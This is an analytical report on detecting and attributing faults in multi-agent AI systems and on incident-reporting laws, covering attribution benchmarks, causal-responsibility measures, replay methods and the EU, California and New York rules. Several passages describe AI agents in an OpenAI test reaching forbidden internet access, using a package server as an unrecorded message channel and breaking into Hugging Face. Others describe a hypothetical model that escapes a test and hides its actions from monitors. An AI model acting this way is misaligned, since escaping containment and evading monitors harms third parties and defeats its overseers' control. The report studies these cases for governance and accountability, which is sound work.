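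Some monitors use the numerical activity inside a model instead of its words, which could in principle expose a problem the model does not write down. Xie treats such signals as an optional addition to records of what a system did, because they are usually specific to one model and may be unavailable once it is in use. The retailer and its harness maker could not obtain them because the model runs on someone else's servers. Neither of Anthropic's postmortems mentions such a monitor, so they provide no evidence that one would have shortened the delays.

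The timing of a check also matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the mathematics of CUSUM to detect when a model begins to make something up within a single response. It cites an earlier finding that the first word or word fragment of an invented passage is fairly easy to detect, scoring near 0.8 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, while later ones score close to 0.5. A monitor that averages over the whole passage could therefore dilute the useful signal at its start.

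### Data that would settle the question

An investigator needs four dates for each incident to distinguish a weak signal from a failure to act: when the fault began, when a monitor with a threshold fixed in advance would have raised an alarm, when a person first received a warning, and when someone acted. A long gap between the first two dates means the signal was weak, a long gap between the second and third means nobody was looking, and a long gap between the last two means people knew and did not act.

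The third interval was long at OpenAI, and the second was long at the retailer. It is unclear which was long for Anthropic's routing error, because the company has not published daily complaint counts. If it released those counts for each model, along with the number of requests and figures for a few normal months beforehand, anyone could run CUSUM on them and see whether an alarm was possible before 29 August.

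For reasoning monitors, OpenAI would need to publish results from both harmless and dangerous runs, which should come from incidents that the designers had not used to improve the monitors. A record of every alert that staff dismissed, and what happened next, would also show whether the advice of 27 June was unusual.

Published postmortems alone are not enough to establish how quickly monitoring can detect a fault, because companies mostly write them about faults that customers noticed and rarely about faults that a monitor caught within minutes. Microsoft's internal records include both kinds, but company policy allowed Chen and colleagues to publish repair times only in unspecified units.

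A company could also create the data itself by planting a harmless fault. The retailer might feed its agent wrong dates for 1% of a set of fictitious customers, without telling the staff who handle alerts. It would know when the fault began, so it could time how long the monitor took to raise an alarm and how long people took to respond.

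## Whether the component that caused a harm can be identified

An alarm can show that an agent is failing too often, but engineers still have to work out which component is responsible. Sometimes they cannot because part of the record is missing, and keeping more records can help. More records do not help when engineers have the whole record but still cannot pick out the step that mattered, or when no single step caused the harm because it came from many actions that were each reasonable.

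### Missing records, hidden steps and diffuse causes

Logs often show what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined 184 failed runs with such logs and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures. An agent that reports a wrong date may have misread a correct one or received a wrong one, and its output looks the same either way. A record of the inputs would show which happened in most such cases.

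Even with complete records, an error and its visible result can be many steps apart. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films shared by two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. To find the mistake, an investigator has to check the comparison made at step 16 against the table from step 12, and extra logging would only lengthen the search.

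The hundred shops whose pricing agents push up the price of heaters are an example of diffuse causation. Suppose heaters become unaffordable if at least 60 agents raise their prices, and all 100 do. An investigator with complete records would find 100 sensible decisions. Reversing any one of them would leave 99 price increases, so heaters would still be unaffordable. Reid and colleagues expect failures across whole populations of agents on public infrastructure, where no central authority governs the agents.

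### Three measures of causal responsibility

The usual legal test, which always gives a yes or no answer, is whether the harm would have happened *but for* a particular act. If it would have happened anyway, the act is not a but-for cause.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in 2004. It counts the smallest number of other acts, k, that would have to change before the act in question became decisive. The act's degree of responsibility is then:

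1 / (k + 1)

An act that is already decisive has a degree of 1. An act that could never become decisive has a degree of 0.

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide the gains from cooperation. To apply it to a harm, an investigator imagines switching off the agents one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's share is the fraction of orders in which switching it off is what prevents the harm.

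Two small systems show how the measures differ. In one, two of the retailer's agents each send an instruction to delete the same order, and either instruction alone is enough to delete it. In the other, one agent copies a wrong address from an email, a second enters it into the order, and a third prints the label. The parcel goes to the wrong house, which would not have happened if any one of the three had not acted.

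| System | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, either sufficient | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Chain of three, all necessary | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| 100 pricing agents, 60 sufficient | None | 1/41 each | 1/100 each |

If either of the two deleting agents had done nothing, the other would still have deleted the order, so by the but-for test neither agent caused the deletion. Removing one instruction makes the other decisive, so k is 1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Each agent's Shapley value is also 1/2. If the agents are switched off one at a time, only switching off the second prevents the deletion, and each agent comes second in half of the possible sequences.

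Every agent in the chain is already decisive, so k is 0 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1. The Shapley calculation gives all the credit in each order to the agent that is switched off first. Each agent comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of a third of the total. For the heaters, 40 other agents would have to change before any one agent became decisive, so k is 40.

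The results differ because the methods measure different things. The but-for test removes one act and leaves everything else as it was. Chockler and Halpern's degree measures how close an act was to being decisive, so the degrees need not add up to 1, and in the chain they add up to 3. The Shapley value divides a harm into shares that always add up to 1, which makes it tempting to use for dividing a bill.

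All three also depend on how someone defines the harm. If heaters became unaffordable only when all 100 agents raised their prices, every agent would be a but-for cause with a degree of 1, even though none had behaved differently.

None of the measures can settle moral or legal responsibility, because they don't account for duties, foresight or whether anyone could have acted otherwise. In the $1 million fire example, the failings of the tool provider, the harness maker and the retailer were all necessary, so the Shapley value would assign each company a third. The imaginary court assigned 50%, 30% and 20% because it judged how careless each had been. The model was also necessary, since the customer would have received no answer without it. If its blameless developer were included, the Shapley value would assign each of the four a quarter.

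An experiment by Saxena and colleagues, cited in *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), found that no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

### Rerunning an incident with one change

Each measure depends on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Investigators can find this out through counterfactual replay. They return the system to the moment before a suspect step, change that step, let the system continue and compare the results.

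Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around this method. In a simulated back office of an online retailer, they collected 62 runs in which an AI agent had failed, with an average of 66 steps. They asked 13 AI models to choose one step in each run and replace the agent's action there. The original agent then continued from that point five times. As a control, which they call a placebo, they also repeated the agent's own action at the same step and let it continue five times. The score is:

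causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five reruns, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five reruns, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

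Agents sometimes recover by themselves, and without a placebo, a useless diagnosis would get credit for those recoveries. In Canale and Soulis's placebo, which repeated the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Of the 62 failures, five were not repaired by any model. A successful repair does not prove that the chosen step was the original cause, because a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake.

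Canale and Soulis could restore every run exactly because their simulated office always responds the same way to the same actions. Real systems are harder to restore. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored copies of each. The copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

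The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and including it removed every difference. A team that compared only its copies would have missed the error, as would a team that looked only at final results, which were the same throughout. The experiment used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, so it does not show how often hidden state would mislead a real investigation.

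Language models add further variation. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input, because a busy server processes requests together, which slightly alters the rounding in its calculations. Researchers who run a model themselves can rerun cases one at a time on an idle server, but customers of a hosted service usually cannot.

Investigators can compare many reruns with the original step to many with the step changed. If the harm occurs in 60% of reruns with the original step and 40% with the changed one, they need about 95 reruns of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

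Reruns only help if investigators can run the relevant model, which METR could not do after the July intrusion. Sardianos and colleagues think investigators should make no causal claim from replay if a hosted model may have changed without notice.

External services are another obstacle, because investigators cannot send real refunds again or attack Hugging Face a second time. They can replay the responses a service gave during the incident, but those cover only the agent's original requests. If the changed agent looks up a different order, there is no recorded response to replay. Editing the agent's history also does not undo its past actions. If investigators remove a mistaken deletion from the history, the file is still missing, so the agent may continue from a situation that could never have arisen.

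Replay is easier when investigators test a whole component instead of searching for a decisive step. In the warranty case, engineers could rerun the wrongful refusals with the old date format, then with an updated tool description. Either change would end the refusals, which would show that both companies' parts were necessary to cause them. OpenAI did something similar when it repeated its tests with the instructions and harness of its public products. The repeated tests showed that the test setup was an important condition for the attack, but they didn't identify a decisive step.

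### How accurately AI models find the decisive step

Most research on automated attribution starts from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. It contains the 184 failed runs that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examined. Of these, 126 came from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and averaged 8.7 steps. The other 58 came from a hand-built system and averaged 51.6 steps. Experts read each log and agreed on the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. They relied on judgement because nobody can rerun the logs.

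The three original methods asked a language model to read the whole log at once, to check it step by step, or to repeatedly halve it to narrow the search. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the methods' best results were 53.5% for finding the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step. On the short logs alone, the three methods found the right step in 15.9% to 17.8% of logs, which is worse than the 19.1% from random guessing, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

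Accuracy has since risen considerably. Liao and colleagues trace how an error spreads from step to step and look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Deng and colleagues map which steps used information from earlier ones, then follow the effects of each suspicious step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.

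| Method | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original methods (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
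| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the original benchmark, a good method now identifies the responsible agent about seven times in ten and the exact step about half the time. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the correct step in 71.7% of runs, which is often close enough for an engineer who plans to read the log anyway.

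A strong model with a simple prompt does about as well as Liao and colleagues' more elaborate method, which they ran on the older GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues' scores for long logs differ by multiples of 3.57 points, which implies that they tested only 28 long logs.

Some recent work has mainly reduced the amount of text a model must process to find the cause of a failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows hand-offs between agents to decide which parts of a log to give a model. Its tests included LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. With two of the models tested, the method beat the most accurate alternative by only 1.8 to 3.3 points, but it processed 66 to 90% less text.

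The 80.3% in the last row comes from *Who&When Pro*, a newer and apparently easier benchmark. Researchers created its 12,326 failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, so they know which step was responsible. The simplest original method, which reads the whole log at once, found the right step in 69.7% of Deng and colleagues' sample from this benchmark, but in only 17.9% of cases on the original benchmark with the same model. An inserted error in an otherwise successful run probably stands out more than an agent's own mistake.

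The older benchmark has weaker labels, and if developers cannot reliably attribute a fifth of its runs, some of those labels may be little better than guesses. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) preserves disagreement between annotators as useful information instead of forcing a single answer. Definitions of the step at fault also vary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which a run went wrong, which may come before the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

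A model can also score well on some benchmarks by always naming the last step, without analyzing the failure. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that this answer was correct 67 to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. On Canale and Soulis's own benchmark, forcing OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step reduced its causal repair score from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

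Few researchers check their answers by replay, which means restoring a saved state and letting the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that used replay, and the other found three. Liao and colleagues' method includes "counterfactual verification", but in this step a language model judges what would have happened.

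When several companies build a product, finding the right agent may not be enough to identify the right company. In the warranty case, a benchmark of this kind would probably label the agent's misreading of the date as the decisive step. But the agent had followed its tool description, and the fault was a mismatch between two companies' software. These accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a method would identify the right company.

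### Audita

Du and Chen designed Audita for factories where an AI model commands robots from different manufacturers. After an accident, the robot maker, the software supplier and the factory's operator each have reason to blame the others. Audita combines records that are hard to forge with a graded measure of causation.

In Du and Chen's system, every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. After an incident, the system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a robot that was locked. It grades the remaining causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility and checks each one by replay. It then reports separately on whether each party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether it helped cause the harm, and how bad the harm was. Separate findings make it possible to record that an agent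 broke a rule without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for a court or insurer to consider, not as a ruling.

Du and Chen ran one set of tests on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems and contained planted faults. They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to name the faulty component and 0.223 for the Shapley value. But the correct grades came from a measure that, like Audita, combines causation with duties, which favours Audita. Without its rules about duties, Audita's error was 0.408, so more than half of its advantage over the language model came from those rules. On the weakest of the three models tested, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita.

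The other tests used simulated robot accidents with structures taken from 42 public accident reports. Audita's error was zero, which mainly confirms that it correctly applies its definitions to cases built to fit them. The results for 300 accidents with no culprit are more informative. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, while the language models named one every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

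Audita could neither replay the runs nor verify the records on Who&When. It found the right agent in 40.8% of runs and the right step in 32.1%. Language models given the original instructions scored 41 to 51% for the agent and 26 to 34% for the step.

Signed records protected Audita from forgery. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy, they framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts, but the same forgeries did not change the result when the records were signed. An insider with a valid signature can still make a victim's harmless message a genuine but-for cause of the harm by misbehaving only when that message is present. This worked in all 600 trials, but Audita did not find the victims at fault because they had breached no duty.

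Audita assumes that agents influence each other only through recorded channels. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita failed to trace some of the responsibility, although it did not shift that share to anyone else. OpenAI's agents used a package server as a message board, a channel that a designer might not think to record.

The calculation also slows as the number of candidate causes grows. Eight take about a second, and each additional one doubles the time, so 20 would take more than an hour and 30 about seven weeks. It does not cover gradual harms without a clear threshold, and Du and Chen have not tested it on physical robots or in a commercial system.

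### HANSARD

HANSARD exists only as a design, and Sardianos and colleagues have published no experiments on it. They assume that the agents under investigation, or even some of the people who run the logs, may try to mislead investigators.

Under this design, independent software records every model request, tool call, message between agents, memory change and delegation. Before launch, the deployer publishes a signed statement of what it will record, so investigators can distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody planned to keep. Each company regularly publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs and reveals their contents only when the law requires it. The fingerprint lets others check that a revealed log is genuine, without the company having to disclose trade secrets beforehand.

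Investigators need a successful replay to claim causation. To name a person or company, they also need matching evidence from independent recorders in different organisations.

Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could spread a harmful task over interchangeable agents so that none is a but-for cause. They call this "attribution laundering" and propose a measure of harm that belongs to the group, the synergy residual:

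ρ = (V − S) / V

V is the reduction in the probability of harm when investigators switch off all the agents at once. S is the sum of the reductions when they switch off each agent in turn while leaving the others on.

For the two agents that can each delete the order, V is 1 and S is 0, so the residual is 1. The heaters also have a residual of 1. For the chain of three, V is 1 and S is 3, so the residual is −2. A residual near 1 therefore indicates that the combination produced the harm and no single agent was decisive. This lets a regulator make a finding about the group instead of concluding only that no one is individually responsible.

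The July intrusion may have been similar, in that another agent might have found the exposed Hugging Face credentials if the first had not. Nobody has tested this by replaying the intrusion.

The residual can mislead when a system has both necessary and interchangeable parts. Suppose one agent must approve a deletion and either of two others can then carry it out. Switching off the approving agent prevents the harm, but switching off just one of the others does not. V and S are both 1, so the residual is 0 even though two agents are interchangeable. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied such mixed cases. A company that runs duplicate agents for reliability could also produce a high residual without trying to hide anything.

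HANSARD and Audita both use a 2015 revision of Halpern's definition of causation, which can identify a cause even when a backup would have produced the same harm. Suppose one agent deletes an order while another stands ready to delete it if the first fails. The first agent is not a but-for cause, because the order would have been deleted anyway. Under the revised definition, investigators hold the second agent's behavior fixed at what it actually did, which was nothing. The order would then have survived without the first agent's action, so the first agent counts as a cause. Du and Chen adapt Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to this definition. Sardianos and colleagues think that the measure no longer applies and instead report how many agents they had to hold fixed.

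### A test across several companies

None of these experiments involved separate companies with their own logs, secrets and lawyers. A convincing test would give several companies a working copy of a shared product, such as the warranty agent, and have an outside team plant faults in it and keep a sealed record of the causes. Some incidents should have one faulty component and others two sound components that conflict. The test should also include interchangeable causes, harm spread over many agents, and incidents in which every component works properly and customers are mistaken.

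The outside team would randomly assign each incident to investigators using the new method or to engineers using their normal tools. Both groups would see only the records that the companies' contracts allow. Before a deadline, they would name the component or components responsible, or state that there was no fault. The outside team would then compare these answers with the sealed ones and record how long each group took.

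If the method is right 80% of the time and ordinary engineers are right half the time, about 40 incidents for each group would probably be enough to show the difference. False accusations need a separate count. To be 95% confident that the method wrongly blames a component in fewer than 5% of incidents where no component was at fault, investigators using it would have to judge about 60 such incidents without a mistake.

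Real incidents have no sealed answer to check a diagnosis against, so the companies would need to test the proposed repair. For a minor fault, they could repair the suspected component for a random half of requests and make an irrelevant change for the rest. If errors decreased only in the repaired half, that component was at least a necessary part of the cause. For a dangerous fault, they would have to run this comparison in a copy of the system to avoid leaving half of the customers exposed. No single repair would stop a diffuse harm, so the companies would have to change many agents at once to confirm that the group had caused it.

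## Whether reporting duties and liability bring faster disclosure

A trial of this kind needs companies that agree to share their records. Reporting laws and lawsuits can force unwilling companies to share them, and supporters hope these measures also lead to faster disclosure of faults. Evidence from other industries shows that a reporting duty can produce many more reports, but there is much less evidence that it makes companies disclose faults sooner.

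### Three reporting laws

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law requiring some AI companies to report serious incidents to a public authority. The table compares the three laws, using Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
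|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system on the EU market | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Same as California |
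| Clock starts | Provider, or in some cases deployer, becomes aware of the incident | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
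| In effect | In practice, from December 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and only the richest developers can afford to train one. The American laws therefore place no duty on a shop, a harness maker or a cloud host that has not trained such a model.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Provisions that the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has nothing to apply to until the postponed rules that define them take effect. Systems already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on Article 73, and only opened a consultation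 on a draft on 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will receive reports about systems whose provider also built the underlying model. National authorities will be responsible for most products assembled from several companies' parts, so one faulty component could produce reports in a dozen countries. Each authority must pass its reports to the Commission immediately, which gives the Commission the best chance of seeing the pattern.

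New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). An earlier version covered only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition of an incident but sets a much shorter reporting deadline.

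### Deadlines that start at awareness

The imaginary retailer's date fault began on 2 March, and a manager recognised it on 30 March. If these laws covered the fault, a 15-day deadline would expire on 14 April, 43 days after it began. A 72-hour deadline would expire on 2 April, 12 days earlier. Even an instant report would come 28 days after the fault began, because a deadline that starts at awareness can't shorten the time before it.

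Such a deadline can discourage monitoring, since the clock doesn't start for a company that never looks for faults. New York's rule partly prevents this, because a developer that has the relevant facts can't gain time by declining to draw a conclusion from them. But the clock still doesn't start until the developer learns those facts.

The laws handle the attribution delay better. In Europe, the 15-day deadline applies whether or not the provider has found the cause, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. California and New York let developers amend their reports.

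The effect of a reporting deadline on OpenAI depends on which discovery it is counted from. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026.

| What OpenAI's staff had discovered | Date | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents were using the package server as a route into the network | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
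| Someone had taken over the package server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

If only the break-in counts, neither a 72-hour nor a 15-day deadline would have made a difference, because OpenAI announced it on 21 July. If the earlier discoveries also count, the 72-hour deadline would have produced three reports before the break-in, and the 15-day deadline only one. An official with those reports might not have stopped the tests, but when Hugging Face told law enforcement about an attack by unknown agents, somebody in government could have suggested calling OpenAI.

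### An intrusion during an internal test

None of the three laws clearly covers those earlier discoveries. Suppose a Californian developer tests a new frontier model's hacking skills before release. The model escapes and breaks into the systems of a company that schedules ambulances. It copies staff records, and the clean-up costs $3 million.

| Version of the intrusion | Article 73 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
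|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hurt | No report | No report |
| Nobody is hurt, but the model hid its actions from the developer's monitors | No report | Arguable |
| An ambulance arrives late and a patient is injured | No report | Report |

Article 73 does not apply to any version, because the model is not a high-risk system on the EU market. The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents during real-world trials of high-risk systems, and a provider that cannot reduce the danger immediately must suspend the trial. These rules cover planned trials that an authority has approved, so they do not apply to an escape from a laboratory.

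In the American laws, harm without an injury must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The first version falls far short of that. The second might qualify because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but this developer was testing hacking, so the exception should not apply. However, the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer judges first whether it does. The third version qualifies because a loss of control has caused an injury.

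Article 55 of the AI Act fits such cases better. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But it is debatable whether this covers a model that never reached the market, like the one behind most of the July intrusion.

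### The AI Kill Switch Act

The sponsors of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, cite the July intrusion as a reason to pass it, but the bill would probably not have covered the intrusion. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

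Covered incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, a model that conceals its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. They count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an event identical to OpenAI's would apparently not trigger the emergency power. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters probably did not have it in mind.

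A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and ExploitGym was structured, so the exclusion might still apply. It would be simpler to limit the exclusion to effects on systems whose owners agreed to the test.

Under the bill, a company subject to an order would also have to preserve the model and its operating data. Preserving them would help investigators only if they could also run the model, which METR could not do.

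The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917, and it has not become law. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, the new chair of the House Democrats, still wanted Congress to pass it in the session that ends in early January. After that, he would have to introduce it again.

### Near misses and public responses

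OpenAI's discoveries before 11 July were near misses from Hugging Face's point of view. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although collecting them is a normal part of detection in mature high-risk industries. They note that the EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already happened. California's clause on deception, by contrast, can require a report before anyone is hurt.

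Some harm goes unreported because nobody sees enough of it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers and deployers may be unable to detect widely spread effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. They also ask how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments, which matters for any law with a threshold. If a faulty model cost each of 200 companies $1 million, the total would pass the Kill Switch bill's $100 million threshold, but each company would see only 1% of that amount.

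Without a legal duty, companies seldom respond in public. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from press reports. Only 48 (5%) had a response from someone allegedly responsible for the system. The database's editors began labelling responses in 2023, and the share among incidents added since then was still only 5.8%.

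The researchers sorted incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether they were the same. Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system drew few formal responses or none. Incidents with unknown developers, mostly deepfakes, led to the strongest demands for new laws. The researchers also found tentative evidence that organisations received fuller responses than individual users did.

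These figures come from press coverage, so they may miss apologies that companies made privately to customers. They also do not measure how quickly anyone responded. Still, they give reason to doubt that better attribution alone would make companies explain themselves.

### Aviation, medical devices and automated vehicles

In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory for air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, kept the reports confidential, and protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, so controllers had clearly been noticing far more incidents than they reported.

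Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so we cannot tell from the figures which mattered more. The figures also measure how many reports people made, not how quickly they made them. The 72-hour deadline ran from the event, which is reasonable for an air traffic controller who sees two aircraft pass too close together but would not work for a date fault that nobody notices for four weeks.

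The best data on reporting deadlines come from medical devices. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of becoming aware of them. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time, 4.5% between one and six months after becoming aware, and 9.1% after more than six months. The remaining reports had missing or invalid dates. Most companies can evidently meet such a deadline, but the study has no comparison from before the duty existed, and it measures delay only from the date of awareness, as the law does.

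Such a measure leaves out problems that nobody reports, as happened for years with the power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts up tissue inside the body. The tool could spread an undetected cancer of the uterus. The FDA first cleared one in 1991 but had received no report of this problem before December 2013, when Amy Reed, a doctor who had been treated with the tool, made her case public. Manufacturers and hospitals had reporting duties for most of that time. By September 2016 the FDA had received 285 reports. A surgeon who used the tool might never learn that the cancer had spread, and the doctor who later treated it might not suspect the tool. Information is similarly split among companies in the AI supply chain, although a software company can search its old records far more easily than a hospital can.

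NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, relied heavily on press reports and complaints to learn about crashes of automated vehicles until June 2021, when it ordered companies to report serious crashes within a day of learning about them. In about ten months, carmakers reported 392 crashes of vehicles with driver-assistance systems, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these figures to compare companies, because they were not adjusted for distance driven and only some cars automatically notify their maker of a crash. There was also no earlier count to compare the figures with.

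The order has not guaranteed prompt or complete reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Cruise, a robotaxi company, reported promptly after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, but left out that the car had then dragged her about six metres. NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million. AI companies may find it even easier to leave out details, because a software incident often involves no bystanders, police or wreckage.

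### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that a company has not volunteered, but it may take years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

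Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent a recording of its crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Police and the victims' lawyers tried to get the data, but Tesla said for years that it did not have it. In 2024 an expert working for the victims recovered data from the car's computer that showed the upload, and Tesla then found the recording. Its lawyers admitted that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

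In August 2025, more than six years after the crash, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, so the division of fault is not final.

The case supports the argument for compelling companies to disclose evidence, since the victims' lawyers obtained data that the police could not, but it doesn't suggest that litigation is quick. Tesla had the recording within minutes, so nearly all of the delay was in disclosing it. A duty to give investigators the data within days, if the regulator had enforced it, would have served the victims better than the right to seek it in court.

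### Penalties, evidence and silence

A $243 million verdict should make other companies more careful with their products and their crash data. It also makes companies more willing to settle. The following month, Tesla settled two more Autopilot lawsuits in California on confidential terms, and evidence from a settled case may never become public.

New York's penalties for failing to report an AI incident are much smaller than the EU's. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting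 Serious AI Incidents*. A fine deters developers from staying silent only if the regulator is likely to discover the incident some other way.

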